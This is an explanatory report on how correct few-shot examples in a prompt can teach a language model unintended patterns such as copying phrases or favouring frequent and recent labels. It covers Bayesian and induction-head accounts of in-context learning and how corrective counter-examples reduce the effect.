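# How few-shot examples in a prompt teach a language model unintended patterns, and how adversarial examples correct them

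## Few-shot examples and the behaviour they are meant to produce

A few-shot prompt gives a language model several demonstrations of a task, each an input with its answer, and then a new input to answer. To sort film reviews into positive and negative, for example, someone might paste in four labelled reviews followed by a fifth without a label. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, only the question and perhaps an instruction. The demonstrations in a few-shot prompt can all be correct and still share a feature their author didn't mean to teach, and the model may then reproduce that feature where the task calls for something else.

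### How a prompt changes the output

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. To generate an answer, software picks one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with $n$ tokens is therefore a product:

$$p_\theta(y \mid c, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid c, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

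Here $x$ is the new question, $c$ is the rest of the prompt (instruction and demonstrations), and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers train chat models further on instructions and human ratings, but the models still generate text one token at a time.

A developer can change a model's answer to a question by fine-tuning the model or by adding examples to the prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled examples, which changes the weights $\theta$, and the change carries over to every later prompt. A few-shot prompt changes only $c$, so its effect lasts only as long as the examples are in the prompt. This effect is usually called in-context learning, though "learning" is used loosely because the weights don't change.

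The method became popular with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model some demonstrations of a task and had it complete further instances "simply by predicting what comes next". They typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fit in its context window of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several.

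Few-shot prompting was attractive mainly because it needed far fewer labelled examples than fine-tuning, which typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands for each new task. For many useful tasks, nobody has that many. Demonstrations also clarify what a short instruction leaves open. In an example from Brown and colleagues, someone asks for a table of world records in the 200 metres, but it's unclear what the table should contain.

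Brown and colleagues also hoped that few-shot prompting would reduce the danger of learning too narrow a distribution, since a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can exploit accidental regularities in it. This looks a bit awkward in hindsight, because a handful of demonstrations is itself a very small dataset, and all of them can easily share an accidental regularity. They credited only zero-shot prompting with avoiding spurious correlations, except for those that are widespread in the pretraining text.

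Current guidance recommends few-shot examples mainly for controlling the form of an answer. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, lists them among the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, and advises varying them enough that Claude "doesn't pick up unintended patterns". Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* gives much the same warning about examples used without clear instructions.

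On reasoning problems, the benefit of few-shot examples has shrunk or reversed. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), better demonstrations gave strong models little or no improvement over a zero-shot prompt on two sets of mathematics problems. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), worked examples taken from datasets significantly worsened the performance of models specialised in reasoning. Examples usually still help with classification. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four demonstrations typically raised GPT-5.2's scores by 1 to 3% and often raised those of the much smaller Qwen3-8B by more than 10%, although the smaller model lost 4.27% in one setting.

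### A prompt for questions about research papers

Suppose a researcher wants a model to answer questions about papers in her field. She writes the instruction "Answer the question about the passage" and adds three demonstrations, which is within the range of three to five that Anthropic's 2025 guide *multishot prompting* recommended. The table shows her demonstrations and two questions she might ask afterwards. All five passages are invented.

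| | Passage | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | We train the tagger on 12,000 sentences from court transcripts. | What data do they train on? | 12,000 sentences from court transcripts |
| Demonstration | The baseline is a logistic regression over word counts. | What is the baseline? | a logistic regression over word counts |
| Demonstration | Two graduate students labelled every document. | Who labelled the documents? | Two graduate students |
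| Agreeing case | Each model trained for nine hours on one GPU. | How long did each model train? | nine hours |
| Conflicting case | The parser scores 81 on news text and 62 on chat logs. | Does the parser do equally well on both? | No, it scores 19 points lower on chat logs. |

The intended task is the rule the author wants the model to follow to get from input to answer. In this prompt, the rule is to answer the question correctly from the passage, in whatever form the answer takes, and to abstain (say that the passage has no answer) when it has none. But all three example answers are phrases copied word for word, so the rule "find the phrase that best matches the question and copy it" fits the demonstrations just as well. An unintended pattern is a rule like this one, which differs from the intended task but also fits the demonstrations, wholly or nearly.

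Both rules give "nine hours" for the question about training time. This is an agreeing case, an input on which the intended task and the unintended pattern give the same answer. The question about the parser is a conflicting case, an input on which they give different answers. The correct answer is "no", but the passage contains no phrase with that meaning to copy. A model that copies might instead return "81 on news text and 62 on chat logs", which is true and relevant but doesn't answer the question.

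The pattern is hard to notice because copying is often correct. *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) contains 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing. People who worked in the field wrote the questions after reading only the title and abstract, and a separate group answered them from the full text. Of the answers, 51.8% were extracts from the paper, 24.2% were in the annotator's own words, 13.9% were "yes" or "no", and 10.2% were "unanswerable". One of the unanswerable questions was "What language are the captions in?" This would also be a conflicting case for the prompt above, since a copying model would return a phrase when it should abstain.

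These proportions give a rough idea of how easily a prompt author could choose only extracts by accident. *Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend* (2022) reports 4,142 extracts among 7,993 answers, so three answers drawn at random would all be extracts about 14% of the time. If the author first set aside the unanswerable questions, perhaps because they look like poor examples, the figure would rise to about 19%. She wouldn't notice the pattern from the answers' length, because the extracts that Dasigi and colleagues collected averaged 14.4 words and the freely written answers 15.6. Prompt authors also don't draw at random. They probably prefer short, tidy answers that are easy to check, which would make extracts even more likely.

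The two kinds of case give a simple measure. The gap is accuracy on agreeing cases minus accuracy on conflicting cases, with the intended task as the standard for both:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{agreeing}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{conflicting}}$$

A model that copied perfectly and did nothing else would score 100% on agreeing cases and 0% on conflicting ones, a gap of 100 points. A model that did the intended task perfectly would have no gap. A single accuracy figure isn't enough to tell the two models apart, because it depends on the mix of questions. The copying model would score about 52% on a test set with the proportions Dasigi and colleagues found, and 100% on one made up of questions like the three demonstrations.

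A model that is bad at everything also has a gap near zero, so both accuracies should be reported with the gap. Conflicting cases also tend to be harder in themselves. The parser question, for example, requires a comparison, while the training-time question requires only a lookup. Some gap would probably appear even without demonstrations, so the fair comparison is with the gap on the same questions under a zero-shot prompt.

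It also helps to look at which wrong answers the model gives. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) does this for models trained to write out their reasoning. The experimenters planted a signal that agreed with the correct answer throughout training. At test time, they broke this link and counted how often the output matched the signal. Accuracy was almost perfect while the link held, but the outputs frequently matched the signal once it was broken. The equivalent measure for the research-paper prompt would be the share of conflicting cases in which the model returns a copied phrase.

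Published tests such as Hindsight Neglect have the same structure. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes this task, a winning entry in a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Its ten demonstrations ask whether someone was right to take a bet, and the correct answer depends on the bet's expected value. In all ten, the people who took good bets won and the people who took bad bets lost, so a model could give the same answers by checking only whether the person won. The test question then describes a man who takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, and wins. The expected value is a loss of $46.70, so the correct answer is no, but the pattern in the demonstrations gives yes. GPT-4 already did well on this task in 2023, so the task is now more useful as a clear example than as a test of current models.

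A prompt can work on every test that resembles its examples and still specify the wrong task. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues gave DeepMind's Gopher model ten correct demonstrations of sums with exactly two unknown values. The model coped with one or three unknowns, but it responded to "6 + 2", which has none, with the question "What's 6?".

### Patterns from training and patterns from the prompt

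If the model copies a phrase when it should have written "no", it may have learned to do so from the three demonstrations, or it might have done the same without them. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), distinguishes these two cases. "Shortcut" is the common term for a decision rule that does well on standard tests and fails under harder conditions. The survey calls a shortcut "instinctive" if it is a preference that the model brings from its training, whatever the demonstrations contain, and "acquired" if it is a pattern that the model picks up from the demonstrations.

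The survey gives an example of a preference that a model brings to the prompt from its training. GPT-4 was tested on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It scored 50% or more when the shift was 1, 3 or 13, the most common values, and below 3% for every other shift. The decoding procedure is the same for every shift, so the difference presumably comes from how often each cipher appears in the training text. A model can also acquire a pattern from the prompt itself. If every example that mentions a city has a negative label and every example that mentions a country has a positive one, the model may label a cheerful sentence about a city not in the prompt as negative. If the labels were swapped, the model should make the opposite error and label a gloomy sentence about such a city as positive.

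A zero-shot run gives a first estimate of how much of the copying the demonstrations cause. Suppose, hypothetically, that the model copies a phrase in 20% of conflicting cases with no demonstrations and in 70% with the researcher's three. The model's existing tendency to copy then accounts for 20 percentage points, and the demonstrations account for the other 50.

That subtraction doesn't separate instinctive shortcuts from acquired ones quite as cleanly as it seems to. Song and colleagues think that instinctive shortcuts may make acquired ones easier to pick up, so a model already inclined to quote might need very few copied answers before it quotes everywhere. They also classify a model's tendency to take surface answers straight from the examples instead of reasoning as instinctive, though they concede that at first glance it seems to depend on those examples.

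Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its demonstrations or only recognised tasks it had met in training. They suspected that this varied by task, since using an invented word probably required new learning, whereas the ability to translate had to come from training. Three examples with answers copied from the text might similarly lead a model to treat the prompt as a familiar kind of reading exercise, in which the answer is always a span of the text. The demonstrations would then have selected a habit the model had already learned in training, and it would be hard to say whether the dem­onstrations or the training caused the behaviour.

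How to correct an error depends on whether the model acquired the pattern from the demonstrations or brought it from training. Rewriting the demonstrations can remove an acquired pattern. A preference from training may persist whatever demonstrations the prompt contains, and even when the prompt plainly contradicts it. McKenzie and colleagues describe a task that redefines π as 462, and the larger models of that time tended to rely more on what they had learned in training and less on the prompt. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for patterns of this kind that changes neither the weights nor the training data. A second model edits the input so that the misleading feature takes other values, and the method then takes a weighted average of the original model's predictions over the edited versions.

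### Two meanings of "adversarial example"

In most of machine learning, an adversarial example is an input that someone has built or chosen to make a model fail, such as an attack on a deployed system or an item in a deliberately hard test. Brown and colleagues use the word this way when they mention "adversarially constructed datasets" that other researchers had designed to be difficult for existing language models.

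In work on few-shot prompts, "adversarial example" can also mean a correctly answered demonstration chosen because the unintended pattern would get it wrong. Such an example works against the pattern and is meant to help the model succeed. From here on, this report uses the term only in this sense. The researcher could make one by replacing her third demonstration with the parser passage, its question and the answer "No, it scores 19 points lower on chat logs." The rule "copy the best-matching phrase" would then no longer fit all her demonstrations, but the intended task still would.

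When the researcher holds the parser question back for testing, it is a conflicting case that helps measure the gap. Adding it to the prompt with its correct answer makes it an adversarial example. The researcher then needs other conflicting cases to test whether it has changed the model's behaviour, because the model could now get this one right by repeating the answer in the prompt.

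## Why correct examples can fit more than one task

The researcher's three copied answers fit many rules, as any short list of examples does. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes an attempt by o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to solve a puzzle made of coloured grids. Each demonstration contained a grey template, and the solution depended on how the template related to a coloured shape. o3's rule was instead to delete the most frequent colour. Grey happened to be the most frequent colour in every demonstration, so this rule picked out the template each time.

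When the examples fit more than one rule, something else must determine which rule the model follows. One explanation is that few-shot prompting works as a kind of inference, in which the model starts with some tendency towards each rule and the examples strengthen its tendency towards the rules that fit them. Another is that components of the network find an earlier, similar passage and repeat what followed it.

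### In-context learning as inference over rules

Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed the first explanation in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). It relies on documents being coherent over long stretches. A short biography typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that predicts text well has to infer what kind of document it is continuing. Xie and colleagues call this hidden kind a "concept". A prompt made of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" is an odd document, because biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". But a model can still infer the concept the lines share and continue with "Polish".

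The same idea works with rules in place of concepts. In a simplified form that considers only the answers, the weight of a rule $r$ after $n$ examples is

$$w_n(r) \propto w_0(r) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, r)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the question and answer in example $i$, $w_0(r)$ is the prior weight of the rule, before any examples, and $p(y_i \mid x_i, r)$ is the probability of that answer under the rule. The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to", and dividing every weight by their total makes them sum to 1. The prediction for a new question is then the weighted average of the rules' predictions. The full version from Xie and colleagues uses the probability of the whole prompt, including the questions and the breaks between examples.

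To compare the intended task $I$ with an unintended pattern $U$, divide one weight by the other:

$$\frac{w_n(I)}{w_n(U)} = \frac{w_0(I)}{w_0(U)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i, I)}{p(y_i \mid x_i, U)}$$

If both rules assign the same probability to the answer in an agreeing case, the last fraction is 1 and the odds between the two rules don't change. They stay the same for any number of agreeing examples, and only a conflicting case changes them.

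### A worked illustration

Suppose all the questions have yes/no answers and there are three candidate rules: the intended task, with a prior weight of 0.1; the unintended pattern, with 0.3; and guessing, with 0.6. The first two rules each give the answer they imply 95% of the time and the opposite 5% of the time. Guessing gives each answer half the time.

With no examples, the chance of a correct answer in an agreeing case is $0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.68$. In a conflicting case, the unintended pattern gives the correct answer 5% of the time, so the chance is $0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.41$, which is 27 percentage points lower.

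Eight agreeing examples multiply the weights of the intended task and the unintended pattern by $0.95^8$, about 0.663, and the weight of guessing by $0.5^8$, about 0.004. The weights become 0.0663, 0.1990 and 0.0023, or 0.248, 0.743 and 0.009 after dividing by their total. The unintended pattern still has three times the weight of the intended task, but both have grown at the expense of guessing, so the gap between them is now about 50 percentage points.

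One conflicting example then multiplies the weight of the intended task by 0.95, that of the unintended pattern by 0.05 and that of guessing by 0.5. The odds between the intended task and the unintended pattern shift by a factor of 19, from 3 to 1 against the intended task to 19 to 3 in its favour. The gap falls to about 12 points.

| Examples in the prompt | Weight of intended task | Weight of unintended pattern | Weight of guessing | Accuracy, agreeing cases | Accuracy, conflicting cases | Gap |
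|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 68% | 41% | 27 points |
| Eight agreeing | 0.248 | 0.743 | 0.009 | 95% | 28% | 67 points |
| Eight agreeing, one conflicting | 0.850 | 0.134 | 0.016 | 94% | 82% | 12 points |

The eight correct examples lowered the model's accuracy on conflicting cases from 41% to 28%. An author who tested the prompt only on agreeing cases would see accuracy rise from 68% to 95% and conclude that the examples had worked. Adding more agreeing examples wouldn't help, because the accuracy gap between agreeing and conflicting cases levels off at 67.5 points. A second conflicting example would reduce the gap to less than one point.

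The illustration assumes three fixed rules, but a real model presumably has a huge number, many of which differ only slightly. It also treats the examples as independent and uses invented prior weights. Finally, it assumes the model picks answers at random in proportion to their probability. If the model instead always gave the most probable answer, as in the analysis by Xie and colleagues, the gap would be 100 points in the first two rows and zero in the third.

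For copied answers, the assumption that matters most is probably that both rules give the example answers the same probability. A free-form answer can be correct in many wordings, so the intended task spreads its probability over all of them, while the rule "copy the best-matching phrase" puts most of its probability on one exact string. If copying makes each example answer twice as probable as the intended task does, every example that fits both rules doubles the odds in favour of copying. Three such examples would turn odds of 3 to 1 into 24 to 1 instead of leaving them unchanged.

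### When more examples are enough

Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction approaches the best possible one as examples accumulate, provided the examples distinguish the right concept from every other. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) derives a similar result in which the error shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, down to a floor set by how closely the real model approximates ideal inference. The rate depends on how hard it is to tell the right task from its closest rival. If an author has picked only cases where the intended and unintended patterns give the same answer, the examples provide no evidence against the unintended one, and the result does not guarantee that adding more such examples will help.

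Xie and colleagues also cover the case where the examples can't distinguish two concepts. They show that the error still shrinks as the individual examples get longer, because concepts that are hard to tell apart produce similar outputs. But this guarantee applies to new questions drawn in the same way as the examples. The two rules give different outputs on conflicting cases, so the guarantee doesn't cover those cases when the prompt contains none of them.

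To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text with five concepts, 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, up to 64, and with their length. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept, and when the prompts used concepts absent from training. The second failure follows from the formula, because a rule whose prior weight is zero keeps that weight whatever examples the prompt contains.

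*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) reports a more direct test on much larger models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. For each of two tasks, the experimenters built one pool of ambiguous examples, which several rules could explain, and one of identifying examples, which pointed more strongly to a single rule. They kept the template and test questions the same and drew two, four or eight examples at a time. The identifying examples consistently gave higher accuracy, and their advantage generally grew with the number of examples. The formula predicts this, because only identifying examples keep shifting the odds as more are added.

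### Which of two patterns a model prefers

An experimenter can indirectly estimate a model's prior preference between two rules by giving it examples that fit both equally well, then testing it on inputs where the rules give different answers. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), Si, Friedman and colleagues did this with the original GPT-3 model, davinci, and with text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

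In one prompt, every review labelled "1" was a positive film review and every review labelled "0" was a negative restaurant review, so the labels could stand for either sentiment or topic. The test reviews, such as a favourable review of a steak, matched one label by sentiment and the other by topic. In this example, GPT-3 chose the sentiment label with 92.4% probability. Adding the instruction "Classify based on the topic" put 98.9% of the probability on the topic label, and replacing "1" and "0" with "movie" and "food" put 99.5% there.

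The full experiment covered four tasks: classifying the sentiment of reviews, detecting toxicity in online comments, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes/no questions about a passage. Si and colleagues paired each task's standard feature with alternatives that could explain the labels equally well. For reviews, the alternatives included length, the final punctuation mark, words in capitals and whether the text contained the word "food". For sentence pairs, they included the kind of source (such as government documents or fiction) and whether all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first.

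Each prompt had 16 examples, eight per label, and both features predicted the label of every example. In all 1,200 test items, the two features predicted different labels, so the shares of answers that matched each feature added up to 100%, and 50% meant no preference. Si and colleagues averaged the results over three sets of examples.

On reviews, both models strongly preferred sentiment. When the alternative was final punctuation, davinci followed sentiment on 98.3% of test items and text-davinci-002 on 99.1%. On the sentence-pair task, davinci followed the standard feature only 31.9% of the time on average, while text-davinci-002 followed it 66.1% of the time. On the yes/no questions, the figures were 38.2% and 73.4%. Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002 may have seen similar tasks in its extra training. In the formula, this would have raised the prior weight of the standard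 answer. Neither model had a clear preference on toxicity.

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards one feature at a time. They added an instruction, added a short explanation to each example, replaced "1" and "0" with meaningful label words, or replaced half the examples with unambiguous ones, which amounts to adding eight adversarial examples. The table gives the average share of answers that matched the chosen feature with the original prompt and after each change. The averages for the standard feature leave out the reviews, because both models already preferred sentiment.

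| Model and chosen feature | Original prompt | Instruction | Explanations | Meaningful label words | Half the examples unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci, standard feature | 39.5% | 41.1% | 53.9% | 51.4% | 52.4% |
| davinci, alternative | 46.9% | 44.5% | 61.2% | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| text-davinci-002, standard feature | 59.1% | 71.3% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 68.5% |
| text-davinci-002, alternative | 30.5% | 54.7% | 64.3% | 54.9% | 51.6% |

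Unsurprisingly, instructions barely helped the model that had no instruction training. It is more surprising that unambiguous examples were not clearly better than the other changes, since only they added new evidence about the labels.

The averages combine very different results for different features. Unambiguous examples raised the share of text-davinci-002's answers based on a review's source (film or restaurant) from 7.6% to 99.3%. For final punctuation, the share rose only from 0.9% to 2.0%. Explanations worked best for punctuation, but they raised the share only to 49.5%, which is still no preference either way.

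The punctuation result is hard to reconcile with the illustration above. If each conflicting example shifts the odds by a factor of 19, eight of them shift the odds by about 17 billion, which should outweigh almost any prior preference. Perhaps the model gave almost no weight to a punctuation rule to begin with, or perhaps each example counted for far less than in the illustration. Si and colleagues found that it was generally hard to steer models towards features unrelated to meaning, such as length and word overlap, and suspect that models have trouble recognising some of them.

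Davinci's results on the sentence pairs show a different problem. When the unintended pattern was the kind of source, davinci gave the standard answer on only 11.5% of conflicting cases, and eight unambiguous examples raised this to 53.4%, which is close to what guessing would give on a two-way choice. The results for the other three features on this task also ended up between 49.7% and 54.9%. The examples seem to have made davinci rely less on the unintended pattern without getting it to do the intended task.

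Si and colleagues tested old models on two-way classification tasks, not on free-form answers. The effect sizes are probably different in current systems, but the same method can be used to test them because it needs only ambiguous examples and conflicting cases.

### How much the labels count

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that wrong answers in examples often hurt performance very little, although they should hurt it a lot if examples work by supplying evidence about a rule. They gave models 16 examples and replaced the correct labels with labels drawn at random from the possible ones. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters up to the size of GPT-3, on classification and multiple-choice tasks, scoring each model's answers in two ways. Performance typically fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and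 1.7 on multiple choice. Examples with random labels were still much better than no examples.

The simple formula is badly wrong here. On a yes/no task with 16 examples and half the labels wrong, the intended task would lose a factor of 19 for each wrong label, and nearly all the weight would go to guessing. Xie and colleagues' full theory is somewhat more accurate because it also counts the text of the questions as evidence about the concept. A prompt full of film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" suggests sentiment classification even when the labels are on the wrong reviews.

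Min and colleagues varied other aspects of the examples to find out where the benefit came from:

- Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences cost 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they tested.
- Replacing the labels with random English words cost 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input. It cost 0 to 2 when the experimenters reversed the direction and scored how well each label predicted the input.
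- Removing the pairing altogether, so that the prompt listed only inputs or only labels, left the model about as good as with no examples, or worse.

They concluded that the examples mainly show the model what the inputs look like, what the possible answers are and how the two are formatted together. The model then does a task it already learned in training. The effect was strongest in MetaICL, a model trained specifically on few-shot prompts. Random labels lowered its score by only 0.1 to 0.9 points.

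Min and colleagues didn't test free-form generation, but their finding is relevant to the researcher's prompt. The prompt's three example answers are all phrases copied from the passage. A model that learns mainly what answers look like from these examples would learn that answers are short pieces of the passage, and it could do so without learning how to get from a question to its answer.

Later work limits the claim that labels hardly matter. Min and colleagues note that Kim and colleagues (2022) found a substantial loss in classification performance when they reversed the labels instead of randomising them. In Min and colleagues' own results, one model, GPT-J, lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial sentences, which isn't visible in the averages. Si and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues (2023) and Pan and colleagues (2023) for the finding that models can learn from reversed or meaningless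 labels, and that the ability to override what the labels normally mean emerges with scale. Larger models therefore use the pairing of inputs and labels. This should make well-chosen counter-examples more effective with them, but they may also be better at picking up an accidental pattern in the labels.

### Copying inside the network

The second explanation involves components called attention heads. At each token, an attention head pulls in information from selected earlier tokens. A model processes text through a series of layers, each with several heads.

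*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat on the mat". The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training.

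An induction head needs two layers, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. In the first layer, a head copies information about each token into the next position, so B's position also records that A came before it. In the second layer, the induction head matches the latest A to the position with a record of A, which is B's, and raises B's probability. A single layer can't do this because B and the latest A initially have no information in common.

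Literal repetition explains little about few-shot prompts, since the new question is usually different from the examples. Olsson and colleagues therefore suggest a looser version, in which the head looks for something similar to A and predicts something similar to B. They found heads that completed literal repeats and also seemed to complete more abstract patterns. In the researcher's prompt, a head that only repeated earlier text would return "Two graduate students" for a new question beginning with "Who". To answer with a phrase from the new passage, the model has to match and repeat a more abstract pattern, the relation between question, passage and answer.

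Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models over the course of training and removed individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed when the models suddenly got better at using earlier text, and changing the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time shifted the improvement by the same amount. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning was mainly correlational. The study measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which isn't the same as accuracy on a few-shot task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with a rival explanation, "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task.

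Copying wording and copying meaning seem to rely on different attention heads. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words or expressions as units of meaning. When they disabled the heads that copy individual tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. Disabling those heads wouldn't necessarily fix the researcher's problem, because a model that reworded the parser's two scores would still not have answered her question.

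### False examples and the later layers

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used examples with wrong labels to trace copying in few-shot prompts. They swapped the labels consistently, so in a toy task every vegetable might be labeled "sport". They tested 11 models on the toy task and 14 text classification datasets, with up to 40 examples for most models.

With 40 examples, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 points less accurate after swapped labels than after correct ones. Random labels lowered its accuracy by 15 points, considerably more than the average drops Min and colleagues reported. The errors were systematic, since on tasks with more than two classes, GPT-J chose the swapped label about twice as often after 40 examples as with none.

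Halawi and colleagues then checked what the model would have predicted if it had stopped early. They converted the internal state after a given layer directly into probabilities for the next token, skipping the remaining layers. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong examples. Beyond a certain depth, it kept improving with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. For GPT-J, this split began between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all the datasets.

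With swapped labels, stopping partway therefore gave better answers than running the whole model. GPT-J scored 37.4% with all its layers and 47.7% without those after the 16th. With correct labels, removing those layers lowered its score by only 1.5 points. GPT-J had the largest gain and isn't typical, since GPT2-XL gained 2.7 points and GPT-NeoX 0.9. Switching off only the attention heads in GPT-J's later layers had almost the same effect as switching off the layers entirely, which suggests that those heads caused most of the drop in accuracy.

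To find the responsible heads, Halawi and colleagues looked for ones that attended to the labels of earlier inputs from the same class as the new input. For "beet", such a head attends to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", all of which are "sport". They selected five heads in GPT-J using only the toy task. Removing these five, about 1% of the total, reduced the difference between correct and wrong examples by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets, with little loss when the examples were correct. Removing five random heads barely helped. When only half the labels were wrong, removing the selected heads reduced the difference by 15.1%.

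Most of the difference remained, so these heads can't fully explain it. The experiments also used examples with false answers, whereas the examples in a prompt like the researcher's are all true. But a head that attends to the labels of similar inputs and promotes them would do the same with correct labels. If the similarity it detects is accidental, the head could also spread an unintended pattern.

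### Where inference and copying predict different results

Inference and copying may describe the same process, since a network could use attention heads to carry out something like the formula. Still, the two descriptions lead to different predictions for some prompts.

The simple formula uses multiplication, so the order of the examples doesn't affect its result, but a model's attention can favour particular positions. When Xie and colleagues put the same four examples in all 24 possible orders, the accuracy of their own small model varied by 10 to 40 points, which the formula can't explain. Evidence on whether large models do Bayesian inference is mixed. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes work in which transformers closely imitated a Bayesian predictor. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports, by contrast, that language models violated a condition that any Bayesian learner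 must meet when the order of the data carries no information. Roughly, if such a learner draws further examples from its own predictions and updates on them, those predictions shouldn't change on average.

The two accounts also differ on how much effect one conflicting example has among many agreeing ones. In the illustration, one conflicting example reduces the gap to about 12 points whether it joins eight agreeing examples or 80. If the model instead divides its attention among similar earlier answers and copies them, a single conflicting example could have little effect among 80 agreeing ones. An experimenter could test this by adding more agreeing examples while keeping the same single conflicting example and varying its position from prompt to prompt.

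For prompt writers, the most important difference is how widely one conflicting example affects the model's answers. Suppose the researcher adds the parser question with its correct answer. If this example counts against the whole rule "copy the best-matching phrase", it should also help the model abstain when the passage doesn't answer the question. If the model instead imitates the answers to similar earlier questions, the example should help mostly with other comparisons.

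The experiments by Si and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations, because their conflicting test items were of the same kinds as their unambiguous examples. A test would need conflicting cases that look nothing like the one in the prompt. Even then, a failure to transfer wouldn't rule out inference, because the examples would also fit the narrower rule of copying a phrase unless the question asks for a comparison.

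## Accidental patterns in labels and inputs

A model can pick up a pattern from the example answers alone. If someone pastes four correctly labelled film reviews into a prompt and three happen to be positive, the model may learn that the answer is usually "positive". This kind of imbalance is common. Someone who draws four reviews at random from an evenly split collection gets an uneven mix 62.5% of the time.

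### Frequent, recent and common answers

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) prompted a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with four correctly labelled film reviews. They varied the number and order of positive and negative reviews, then counted how often the model answered "positive" on a test set with equal numbers of both. When one label was more common in the prompt, the model usually favoured it heavily.

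The model also favoured whichever label came last. After two positive reviews followed by two negative ones, it strongly preferred "negative", even though the prompt was balanced. After three positive reviews and one negative, nearly 90% of its answers were "negative", so the latest label outweighed the most frequent one. Of the 16 equally likely label sequences for four random reviews, only four are balanced and end with two different labels, so an author who doesn't check has a three in four chance of writing a prompt that is unbalanced or ends with a repeated label.

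The order of the examples could matter as much as which examples were chosen. Rearranging four reviews could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. Even with 16 examples, accuracy varied a lot between prompts.

A prompt with a single example is an extreme case because that example's answer is both the most frequent and the most recent. When GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 topics, its average accuracy was 36.0% with no examples and 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues attributed such drops to the model often repeating the example's label.

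The same thing happened with free-form answers. In a test of factual knowledge, the model saw four examples and then completed sentences such as "Obama was born in". It repeated one of the four example answers in 50.2% of its predictions, although one of those answers was correct only 24.7% of the time. It overused the first and second answers by 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points, and the third and fourth by 14.3 and 16.1.

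Zhao and colleagues also found that GPT-3 is more likely to output words that are common in its pretraining text. With no examples in the prompt, it predicted the topic "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the test set contained equal numbers of each. This bias comes from training, so balancing the labels in a prompt can't remove it.

Together, these effects typically shifted all the answers towards one label. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave too many negative reviews a probability above 50% of being positive. Raising the cut-off to 68% would have made it 94% accurate. The model could evidently still tell positive reviews from negative ones, which is why calibration, a correction to the output probabilities that Zhao and colleagues proposed, can help. Moving the cut-off wouldn't help much if a model had learned the wrong rule, because it can then be confidently wrong on cases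 where that rule and the intended one give different answers.

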